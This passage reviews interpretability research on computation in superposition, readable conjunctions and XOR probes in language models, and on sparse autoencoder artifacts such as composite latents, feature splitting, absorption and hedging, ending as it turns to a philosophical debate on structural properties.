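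In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work out the constants for a related problem. They give every pair its own threshold unit and calculate how many dimensions the stored vector needs for these units to read it correctly. When k of m features are active and k is small enough compared with m, the vector needs between 2 and 16 times k log m dimensions. The multiple depends on how the thresholds are set and on whether errors must be rare on average or merely absent from almost every trial. For 1,000 features with ten active, their more general formulas give roughly 1,030 to 1,470 dimensions. The formulas are exact only in the limit of large k and m, but they suggest that superposition saves nothing in this case, because 1,000 dimensions would give each feature its own.

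### Lower bounds and conjunctions made to order

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a counting argument to prove a limit in the other direction. Their argument applies to an architecture that can compute any list of m′ pairwise conjunctions, in any order, if its weights are set correctly. Each list has m′! possible orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must hold about m′ log m′ bits. If the weights form n × n matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry, n must be at least proportional to √(m′ log m′).

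For 499,500 conjunctions, this formula gives a few thousand neurons. That doesn't rule out the figure of 100, because the bound applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list. Adler and Shavit point out that it doesn't constrain any particular list. If the order doesn't matter, there is only one set containing all pairs, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

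Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their bound, with about √m′ log m′ neurons. For features that appear in few conjunctions, it assigns a random set of neurons to each conjunction the network needs and connects both features to that set. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a set of neurons to each feature, and these sets are large enough for any two to overlap.

This difference matters for the dispute over features because a network that uses overlapping sets for its features makes every conjunction readable, whether or not the network needs it. If the network instead builds specific conjunctions for its task, most of the readable ones are ones it needs. Adler and Shavit report that later work found this second method in small networks trained in the usual way, so unneeded conjunctions aren't inevitable.

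### What trained toy networks learn

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute all pairwise conjunctions, typically for 100 features with three active and a layer of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron. The networks learned to connect every neuron to every feature, unlike the sparse wiring of Hänni and colleagues. Each connection had one of two weights, typically about 0.1 and −0.25.

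For any pair of features, such as blue and square, this divides the neurons into four groups. Group A has the positive weight for both features, and group C has the negative weight for both. B1 has the positive weight only for blue, and B2 only for square. If each neuron has a constant of 0.05 and no other features are on, the outputs are as follows.

| Group | Neither | Blue only | Square only | Blue and square |
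|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the conjunction. Other features add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group. With different readout weights, the same neurons can produce any other function of blue and square, including XOR.

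Every neuron contributed to every conjunction, even when Newgas provided enough neurons for one per pair. A conjunction such as "blue square" would be readable from such a network, but no neuron would be dedicated to it. The method needs sparse inputs. With ten or more active features, the networks began to use cruder solutions, such as approximating a conjunction as 0.4 times the sum of its parts.

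Another toy network, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced with their method for decomposing weights, turned out not to compute in superposition. It has 50 neurons and has to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like a sign of superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, recount how Bhagat and colleagues found another explanation in 2025. A connection that carried the input past the neurons had the same effect as mixing other inputs into each target, and the network did well by exploiting this mixture. Without the connection, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the others.

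Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then changed the training loss from the square of the error to its fourth power, which penalises large errors much more heavily. The network now handled all 100 inputs about equally well. The solution that ignores half the inputs had about 28 times the loss. Each input activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to ten to twelve combinations.

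So training can produce computation in superposition, but a small change to the loss can determine whether it does. The task also involved no conjunctions. This result and Newgas's networks, whose training rewarded every conjunction, show what networks can learn when the task requires it. Language models are trained on a different task, which doesn't reward computing every possible pair.

### Conjunctions that nobody asked for

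A network may not need any training to make conjunctions readable. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights will do, as long as few features are active. Four neurons are enough to show why:

ab = ½ [ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)]

If both features are on, the four outputs are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the result is 1. If only a is on, the outputs are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the result is 0. The result is also 0 if only b is on or neither is. The first two neurons give a and b weights of the same sign, and the other two give them weights of opposite signs. A large random layer contains many neurons of both kinds for every pair of features, so a readout can add the outputs of the first kind and subtract those of the second, even though nothing in the layer was designed for that pair.

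Hänni and colleagues conclude that a probe may detect a concept that later layers never use. They see this as a reason for caution about how many sparse autoencoder features a model actually uses. Defenders of composite features therefore can't rely on a successful probe for "blue square", because a probe would also succeed on a random layer for every pair of features, including pairs that nobody would count as a composite feature.

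A feature can also be readable in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, some threshold separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't, but the gap between them may be too small for the network to use. In the stronger sense, the reading is always within a small error of 1 for inputs that have the feature and of 0 for those that don't.

Suppose a point can lie anywhere in a square centred on the origin, and the two features are "right of centre" and "above centre". A probe can read either feature perfectly in the weaker sense, but no single ReLU layer, however wide, can make their conjunction readable in the stronger sense. As Hänni and colleagues point out, some points lie arbitrarily close to the dividing lines, so the layer would have to respond infinitely steeply to give a reading near 1 on one side and near 0 on the other. A high score on a linear probe usually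 shows only that a feature is readable in the weaker sense.

### Do language models represent arbitrary XORs?

The most discussed case of readable but apparently useless combinations involves XOR. Since XOR equals a + b − 2ab, a probe that can read two features and their conjunction can also read their XOR. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) set out to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models often represent such combinations, but ended up agreeing with it.

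Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Each statement began with "Alice" or "Bob", did or didn't contain "not", and was true or false. He trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the statements for training and the rest for testing.

The important probe was for the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*", a property with no obvious use in predicting text. The probe had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. So did XOR probes in several variations of the experiment, including one with randomly generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

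The baseline for XOR probes in these experiments is 75% rather than 50%. A probe for "a or b" gives the right answer for XOR in three of the four cases, so a probe can reach 75% on any model in which both parts are readable, even if the model doesn't represent their combination.

The replies to Marks's post include two attempts to find the effect elsewhere, with weaker results. One person added "Alice" or "Bob" to Amazon reviews and probed an unnamed internal model for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Probes for the name and the sentiment exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. The commenter described the result as low-confidence. Another group tested Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, and exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. The effect may therefore depend on the model or the properties involved.

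The replies also exposed a flaw in the original test. Some probes had scored well below 50%, which shouldn't happen if the training and test data are independent. But with only 1,500 statements of each kind, splitting them made the two sets dependent. If most statements about India in the training set happened to be true, most of those left for testing were false, and a probe that associated India with truth would do worse than guessing. Marks reran the probes on 10,000 generated texts as a check. The flaw lowers scores, so it doesn't explain why the XOR probes did so well.

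### Why a useless XOR might be readable

One explanation is that any large network produces such combinations by accident, as the theorem about random layers suggests. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each of LLaMA's parameter matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall statistics of the weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled model, but the XOR probe's accuracy didn't exceed 75%.

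This result counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that only a few features are active and that each makes up a sizeable part of the activation. In one commenter's small experiment with random networks, XOR became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature.

A second explanation is that features interfere slightly while the model computes them. The activation for each of the four cases can be written as

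x(a, b) = x₀ + a·u + b·v + ab·e

where u and v are the directions of the two features and e is whatever is left over when both are present. For example, if an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier words) helps to carry both features, it may carry slightly less of each when both are present. The vector e is then a by-product and not a message to later layers. But if it points out of the plane of u and v, a probe can read the XOR from it. Even a very short e is enough if the activations vary little in that direction for other reasons.

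Marks gave the most weight to a third explanation. A model may compute many useful features that happen to correlate with the conjunction, and a probe can add up their weak signals. He still found it somewhat surprising that this could produce nearly perfect accuracy.

The combinations could also be useful. A model might compute many of them in its early layers because those layers lack the information to select the ones the rest of the text will require. This is especially plausible for an XOR with "not", since "not" reverses whether a statement is true.

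These explanations can all be partly right. Most of them predict that the XOR has a weaker signal than its parts, and Marks found that it did. When he ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared in the first and "Alice" in the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

The weakness of the XOR signal also helps explain why ordinary probes work. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "true" only on statements without "not". On these statements "true" and "true XOR *not*" always agree, so the probe uses both directions. On statements with "not", the XOR signal reverses and counts against the truth signal. If the two are equally strong, they cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. But if the XOR signal is only a fifth as strong and the probe weights each direction by its strength, the probe's score only falls from 1.04 to 0.96, which hardly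 matters. In Marks's experiments, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, while one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it.

### Changing the conjunction and nothing else

To find out whether a network uses a readable conjunction, researchers have to change the conjunction, leave its parts alone, and see whether the network behaves differently. The equation for x(a, b) shows how to do this. First, they estimate the leftover vector from the average activations in the four cases:

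e = x(1,1) − x(1,0) − x(0,1) + x(0,0)

They then give the network a blue square and subtract e from the activation, leaving the activation that "blue" and "square" would produce if their effects simply added up. If the output changes, later layers were using the conjunction. If it doesn't, the conjunction in that layer was probably a by-product, at least for that output.

The vector e may partly overlap with the directions for blue and square, in which case subtracting all of it would also change the information about blue and square that later layers receive. Researchers can avoid this by removing only the part of e that doesn't affect the probes for blue and square. They should also try random changes of the same size, because any large enough change will alter the output.

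A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. If removing "blue square" leaves the output unchanged, the network may still use the conjunction, because "blue" and "square" are still there and a later layer needs only one neuron to compute their conjunction again. Removing the conjunction from every later layer as well would help to rule out recomputation.

The edit also tests something that γ does not measure. A nonzero γ shows that the output depends on the combination, but not whether the network relied on the conjunction in a given layer or computed it elsewhere.

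The digit-pair swap by Lindsey and colleagues comes closest to the full test, because it changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer without changing the digits in the prompt. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a similar swap in their toy network. They moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, and the output switched to the second input every time. This shows that the network uses these combinations of neurons, but each combination represents a single input, not a conjunction.

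Marks's XOR experiments used only probes. To find out whether LLaMA uses the XOR of "Alice" and "not", someone would have to remove it while keeping both words readable, then check whether the model's next-token predictions change.

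## Whether composite features come from the network or from the sparse autoencoder

Marks found his combinations with probes, but most reported composite features, such as "Einstein", are latents of sparse autoencoders. Training pushes an autoencoder to use few active latents, and one latent for "blue square" can replace separate latents for "blue" and "square". A "blue square" latent could therefore appear even if the network stores only "blue" and "square".

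### Why the sparsity penalty favours composites

Suppose a network represents a blue square as d(blue) + d(square), where the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each property reconstructs this activation with two activities of 1, which sum to 2. Another autoencoder has a single latent for blue squares, which points along the sum of the two directions. That sum has length √2, but a decoder direction must have length 1, so the latent needs an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the composite latent reduces the sparsity penalty by 29% and halves the number of active latents. Using composite latents requires a larger dictionary, with nine latents instead of six for three colours and three shapes, but the loss has no term for dictionary size.

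When objects have more attributes, a larger dictionary can hold larger composites. The table shows this for objects with ten attributes, each with ten possible values, again with perpendicular directions of length 1.

| Attributes per latent | Latents needed | Active on each object | Sum of activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 7.07 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 2 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1 | 3.16 |

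A dictionary of 500 latents is already enough for pairs. Each combination also has to appear often enough in training for the autoencoder to learn a latent for it, which limits larger groups in practice.

Composites can reduce the sum of the activities even when the strengths differ. If blue has strength 1 and square has a smaller strength s, the autoencoder can give "blue square" an activity of 1.41s and "blue" an activity of 1 − s. The activities then sum to 1 + 0.41s, compared with 1 + s for the two simple latents. Two latents are active either way, so a composite helps an autoencoder that limits the number of active latents, as the Top-K design does, only when the composite replaces both of its parts.

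### Toy networks with known features

In 2024, researchers tested this on a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues. Its inputs had four features, which can stand for two colours and two shapes, and each input contained one colour and one shape. The network compressed each input into two numbers. It stored the colours in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes in opposite directions along the other. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed activations. A latent along an axis would represent a single colour or shape, while a latent along a diagonal would represent a pair such as "blue square".

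In the first dataset, the colour and the shape always had equal strength. Most latents pointed along the diagonals, and only one of five autoencoders found even one of the four original features. Commenters objected that this wasn't a failure. With equal strengths, every activation lies exactly on a diagonal, and nothing in the autoencoder's training data shows that the researchers had started from colours and shapes. One of the researchers agreed that the real features of this dataset weren't the intended ones.

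In the second dataset, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, so the activations filled a square. Almost all the autoencoders still learned the diagonals, because these incur a lower penalty. If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, latents along the axes have activities that sum to a + b, which is 1 on average. Latents along the diagonals can also rebuild the activation exactly, but their activities sum to √2 times the larger of a and b, which is 0.94 on average, making the penalty about 6% lower. There are only four diagonals, so learning them doesn't require a larger dictionary.

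This saving depends on features having opposite directions. If red is the opposite of blue, adding some "red square" to a "blue square" cancels part of the blue and leaves a strong "square" and a weak "blue". A network with more dimensions needn't store its features this way.

In a third dataset, 75% of inputs contained only one feature. Representing a lone feature of strength *a* takes a total activity of *a* along the axes but 1.41*a* along the diagonals, so the penalty alone should favor the axes once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. The autoencoders found the original features more often than before, but not reliably. Some of the composites they learned instead were therefore probably poor solutions that training got stuck in. One commenter suspected the same problem in the first experiment and attributed it to the tiny number of dimensions. Another recalled an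 earlier toy experiment with many more features and dimensions, in which some settings had worked perfectly.

### Splitting and absorption

Features in language are often nested. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so in a network that represents both properties, "comma" never occurs without "punctuation mark". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had seen with base64. As the dictionary grows, a single latent for punctuation may be replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The general property then has no latent of its own but remains a component of each specific latent's direction, so the latent that appears to represent "comma" actually represents "comma" plus "punctuation mark".

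Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B had one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants "starts with L" can use both. The researchers were more worried about a variant they call feature absorption, in which a general latent remains but fails to activate in some cases where it should, and these failures are hard to notice.

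Their main example comes from prompts that ask the model for a word's first letter. One autoencoder with about 16,000 latents had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

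Chanin and colleagues then switched off individual latents and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter fell. On "short", switching off the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent before switching it off, there was no significant effect. So for this task the model was using the "starts with S" part of the latent and not the rest. This is better evidence that the composite comes from the autoencoder than just finding a composite latent, because it shows that the network separately uses a part that the autoencoder did not split out. The rest of the latent could still matter for other outputs.

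The penalty arithmetic is the same as for blue squares. Let p be the share of inputs where a general and a specific feature occur together, and q the share where the general one occurs alone. With a latent for each feature, the latents' activities sum to 2p + q on average. If the specific latent absorbs the general feature, the general latent can switch off whenever the specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the sum to p + q without any reconstruction error. Their proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer. If its length is fixed at 1, the sum is 1.41p + q, still below 2p + q.

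In their toy experiment, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all four features when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, the autoencoder learned the absorbing solution for those two and recovered the others correctly. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a perfect hierarchy.

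To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words the probe classified correctly but the first-letter latents missed. They counted a miss as absorption only if a single other latent had a dominant effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rates were higher in larger and sparser autoencoders. These rates are probably too low, because the rule excludes cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the first-letter latent is only weakly active. The test also covers only spelling, which is unusually easy to check.

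### When the dictionary is too small

Using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption can cause a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes. When two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent picks up part of the other feature, because reconstructing both poorly gives a smaller error than reconstructing one perfectly.

They demonstrated this with a single latent and two perpendicular features. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the specific feature was present in a fifth of those and nowhere else. The latent learned a direction with about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one. A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the latent reads and writes along the same direction and t is the amount of the specific feature relative to the general one, the squared error is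 smallest when

t / (1 − t²) = p / q

with p and q as before. Here p is 0.05 and q is 0.20, so t is about 0.24.

A larger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because mixing in the specific feature doesn't make the latent active on more inputs. It did help when the features were only positively correlated, so that each sometimes occurred alone. When the features tended to exclude each other, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the second one, and a larger penalty again made no difference.

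The resulting latent looks much like the merged directions in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where the network itself had merged the features. With hedging, the network still stores both features separately and only the autoencoder merges them. A researcher can't tell from the latent alone which has happened.

To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. Large movement suggests that the old latents had contained parts of features that now have their own latents. They subtracted the movement expected by chance and compared the result with that of an autoencoder given the same extra training but no new latents. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred in those with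 65,536.

Researchers therefore have at least four distortions to consider when they find a latent.

| Distortion | What the autoencoder learns | Example | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | one latent for several independent features | "red triangle" | larger dictionaries |
| Splitting | specific latents in place of a general one | "comma", "full stop" and "question mark" | larger dictionaries |
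| Absorption | a general latent with gaps | "starts with S", except for "short" | larger dictionaries |
| Hedging | a latent that contains part of a missing feature | "punctuation mark" with a little "comma" | smaller dictionaries |

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues try to prevent absorption by changing the loss. Their Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Every dictionary has to rebuild the activation without using the latents outside it. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss with an ordinary sparsity penalty is

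L = Σₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ Σᵢ≤ₘ fᵢ)

where the outer sum runs over the chosen sizes. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for female words, and a latent for the name "Lily" appears only in a larger one. The smallest dictionary can't use the "Lily" latent, so if the general latent switched off on "Lily", its reconstruction of that name would suffer.

On artificial data in which some features occurred only together with others, the Matryoshka autoencoder recovered features close to the original ones, whereas an ordinary autoencoder's general latents switched off when a more specific one was active. The "Lily" example comes from a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent.

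On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka autoencoders had much less absorption than ordinary ones. Their decoder directions were also less similar, which Bussmann and colleagues interpret as a sign of fewer composites. They were better at detecting and removing specific concepts, but slightly worse at reconstruction. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, results on a standard benchmark show that Matryoshka autoencoders also reduce splitting and composition.

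The smallest dictionary inside a Matryoshka autoencoder is still small enough to suffer from hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that the method reduces absorption but increases hedging. They could improve the balance by changing each dictionary's weight in the loss, but they couldn't remove either problem.

These comparisons keep the network the same and change only the autoencoder. If a composite latent disappears under a different loss, the original loss was at least partly responsible for it. But the disappearance doesn't show that the network lacks the composite, because nesting favours general latents by design. Suppose the pictures combine three colours and three shapes. If the smallest nested dictionary has six latents, it can rebuild all nine pictures perfectly only by using simple latents. If it has nine, all nine composites fit, and they have a lower penalty than simple latents.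 The researcher's choice of dictionary sizes can therefore decide which kind of latent appears.

### Comparing dictionaries by stitching

Leask and colleagues asked what the extra latents in a larger dictionary contribute. They trained eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and also used two published ones for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. In a method they call stitching, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed.

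If adding a latent lowers the error, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If adding it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already represented the latent's information, and the combined dictionary now counts it twice. Such a latent is called a reconstruction latent, and it helps only if it replaces its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

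Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classify them by direction. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They call the latent novel if the cosine between the two directions is below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds by looking at which latents lowered the error when added, so the thresholds are rules of thumb. Because they differ between the models, no single number can define "the same feature" in general.

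By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller dictionary have a cosine of about 0.3 with it. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. This shows that small dictionaries leave some features out, which is a different problem from representing features too coarsely.

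Leask and colleagues exchanged the reconstruction latents by linking every pair of latents above the threshold and swapping each linked group as a whole. They could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups. The swaps usually reduced the number of active latents, so the larger dictionaries represented much of the same information more sparsely.

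Some groups contained one latent from the smaller dictionary and several from the larger one, as expected from splitting. But some latents in the larger dictionary were similar to several in the smaller one. A "blue square" latent in the larger dictionary would be similar in this way to separate "blue" and "square" latents in the smaller one. A feature could also show this similarity if it lay between two others without consisting of them, so Leask and colleagues looked for a more direct test.

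### Breaking latents into smaller ones

For their test, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder whose data are the decoder directions of another autoencoder instead of a network's activations. It learns to reconstruct each direction from a few meta-latents. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, with 2,304 meta-latents and an average of four active for each direction.

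The best-known result is for a latent that responds to Albert Einstein. Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a blog post on the same method, list its meta-latents and their activities:

| Meta-latent | Activity |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
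| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words that start with a capital E | 0.19 |

Most of this list makes sense, although relativity and quantum mechanics are missing. Other decompositions are less convincing. For example, a latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The most common meta-latent has no clear meaning.

Overall, the meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. This is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would explain only about 5% of an unrelated direction. But almost half of the variance remains unexplained, and the explained share seems to be smaller for the Einstein latent. If the six meta-latents in the table were perpendicular, the squares of their activities would account for about 37% of that latent's direction.

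Leask and colleagues also tested whether the parts were informative. They gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% for guessing. This shows that the parts are related to the whole, but not that the network builds the whole from them. A list such as "science, fame, Germany" could be enough to pick out Einstein among five random options even if the network didn't build his representation from those parts.

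A test with cities gave more direct evidence about the network. In the GPT-2 dictionary, Tokyo and Paris each have a latent, and when Bart and colleagues replaced Tokyo's with Paris's, every attribute they measured for Tokyo changed. The model placed the city in France and Europe, with French as its language and the euro as its currency. When they changed only some of the meta-latents, the language and currency switched to French and the euro, but the model still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia. A single latent for each city doesn't allow such a partial edit.

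This success was limited. Bart and colleagues tried only three cities, and they compared the scores of a few possible answers rather than the text the model would write. After the partial edit, Japan was only slightly ahead of France. They searched all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents but could produce only four of the fifteen possible patterns of change. One of the edits that worked added a meta-latent for words containing "-us", which moved Tokyo to France for no obvious reason.

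Bart and colleagues caution that the decomposition leaves an error, which may contain something unique to Einstein or may itself be decomposable. They add that the meta-latents needn't be at a lower level than the original latents, since "Albert Einstein" could be a more suitable unit than "man" for some purposes. They don't claim to have found the true atoms of the network, and they wouldn't be surprised if meta-latents were no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of the same size.

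They have some evidence for that last point. Many meta-latents closely resemble latents in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from small ordinary dictionaries and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. The size of the dictionary may therefore matter more than the "meta" step. A meta-SAE is as prone to learning composites as any other sparse autoencoder, and if it had as many meta-latents as there are latents, it could copy each latent.

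One commenter argued that even an ideal dictionary might allow a small, slightly inaccurate meta-SAE, which could use fewer latents by ignoring rare properties. Another pointed out that a meta-SAE counts every decoder direction equally, whether its latent is active once in a hundred tokens or once in a million. It will therefore describe rare subjects in more detail, and common subjects in less detail, than an ordinary autoencoder of the same size.

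### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If latents correspond to the network's own units, autoencoders that start from different random weights should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by training autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Two autoencoders trained on the same data shared only about 30% of their latents.

Other results are more encouraging. In the GPT-2 experiments of Leask and colleagues, 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in another dictionary of the same size. Peng and colleagues found matches for 26–59% of features when they changed the training text. These figures come from different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so they don't give a single rate of agreement. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that nested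 training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs.

Low agreement between runs casts doubt on any claim that a dictionary is the unique description of a layer, but it doesn't show that the unmatched latents are artificial. If a layer had a million equally easy-to-find features and each run found 131,000 of them at random, two runs would share about 13% of their latents even though every latent was real.

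A high rate of agreement between autoencoders doesn't show that a composite feature comes from the network. In every run, the penalty is lower for one "blue square" feature than for separate "blue" and "square" features, so two autoencoders could agree on the composite because they share a loss. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to vary the loss and the dictionary size as well as the random starting weights.

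### Judging the dictionary as a whole

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes five criteria for a dictionary of atomic interpretable units. Each latent should stand for one concept, each concept should have only one latent, the dictionary should cover all the concepts, every latent should be used, and only a few latents should be active on any input. The first four criteria describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, and the last keeps explanations short enough to read.

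These criteria can't be used to decide between simple and composite features, because the result depends on the list of concepts. A single latent for "blue square" satisfies all five criteria if "blue square" is on the list, but fails the first if the list contains only "blue" and "square". The researcher therefore has to choose a level of detail before the evaluation.

The evaluation covered more than 600 autoencoders. It tested whether a latent stands for one concept by having a language model write an explanation of the latent, then having a language model use that explanation to rank three examples by how strongly they activate it. A random guess would be right one time in six. The ranking was correct 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest share of the activity, compared with 64.1% for the others. The gap is small, and it didn't appear in two of the seven designs.

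The same group of latents also had more near-duplicates, typically 1.64 times the dictionary's average per latent. Some of these near-duplicates show a kind of composite that the penalty arithmetic doesn't cover, which the paper calls feature sharding. Two latents can have almost the same decoder direction but be active in different contexts. For example, an autoencoder might have one latent for colour in one kind of sentence and another for colour in a different kind. Each would look like "colour and context" to anyone reading the examples on which it is active, though both write almost the same "colour" direction.

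A pair of latents in a small language model, Pythia-160M, shows how this works. The first was active mainly on "the" and the second mainly on possessives such as "whose". In the test text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times on the same token. The researchers added each latent's direction to activations where neither latent was active. Both directions raised the model's score for the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their overall effects on the test were very similar (cosine 0.94). So later layers seem to respond to the two directions in much the same way, and the distinction between "the" and possessives lies mostly in when the autoencoder's latents are active.

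That is only one pair. In a wider analysis of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% of pairs were active at largely separate positions, which is necessary for sharding but doesn't prove it. Researchers should look at both what a latent adds to the activation and the texts on which it is active, because the two can suggest different features.

### How much a latent or a decomposition can prove

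A composite latent is weak evidence of a composite feature in the network, because the autoencoder would often learn one even if the network stored only the parts. Suppose, for illustration, that an autoencoder learns a "blue square" latent for 90% of networks that have a feature for the combination and for 60% of networks that store only the parts. If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, finding the latent makes the combination only one and a half times as likely as the parts alone.

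A successful decomposition is also weak evidence that the network uses simple features. Directions for related things tend to be similar, so a meta-SAE can rebuild part of the "Einstein" direction from "scientist" and "German" whether or not the network built it from them. The neurons that Yona and colleagues found for individual people suggest how a network could use both composite and simple features. An early neuron might respond to the whole name and then add a vector that contains directions for science, fame and Germany. A meta-SAE could break that vector into meaningful parts even though the network treated the name as a unit one step earlier.

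Researchers could divide the "Einstein" direction into the part its meta-latents explain and the part left over, then remove each in turn while the model answers questions about Einstein. If removing the leftover part made the model forget facts particular to Einstein, but not that he was a German scientist, the meta-latents wouldn't be enough to explain how the model uses this latent. The leftover part might still consist of simple features that 2,304 meta-latents were too few to capture. A larger meta-SAE could look for them, but it would need well under 49,152 meta-latents, or it might just learn "Einstein" again.

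## The philosophical debate over structural properties and what it implies for features

Breaking "Einstein" into "scientist", "German" and so on assumes that one property can be part of another. Philosophers have long debated whether that makes sense, and much of the current debate goes back to 1978, when David Armstrong introduced the idea of a structural property. He understood properties as universals, which are wholly present in each of the many objects that can share them. On this view there is only one property of being hydrogen, however many hydrogen atoms exist, and much of the difficulty with structural properties comes from this.

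### Red and round, and methane

In *Structural Universals*, Fisher (2018) distinguishes conjunctive properties, whose constituents belong to the whole object, from structural properties, whose constituents belong to its parts. Fisher's example of a conjunctive property is being red and round, since an ornament that is red and round is also red. The example of a structural property is being methane. A methane molecule consists of one carbon atom bonded to four hydrogen atoms, but the molecule itself is neither carbon nor hydrogen. The parts don't have the structural property either, since no single atom is methane.

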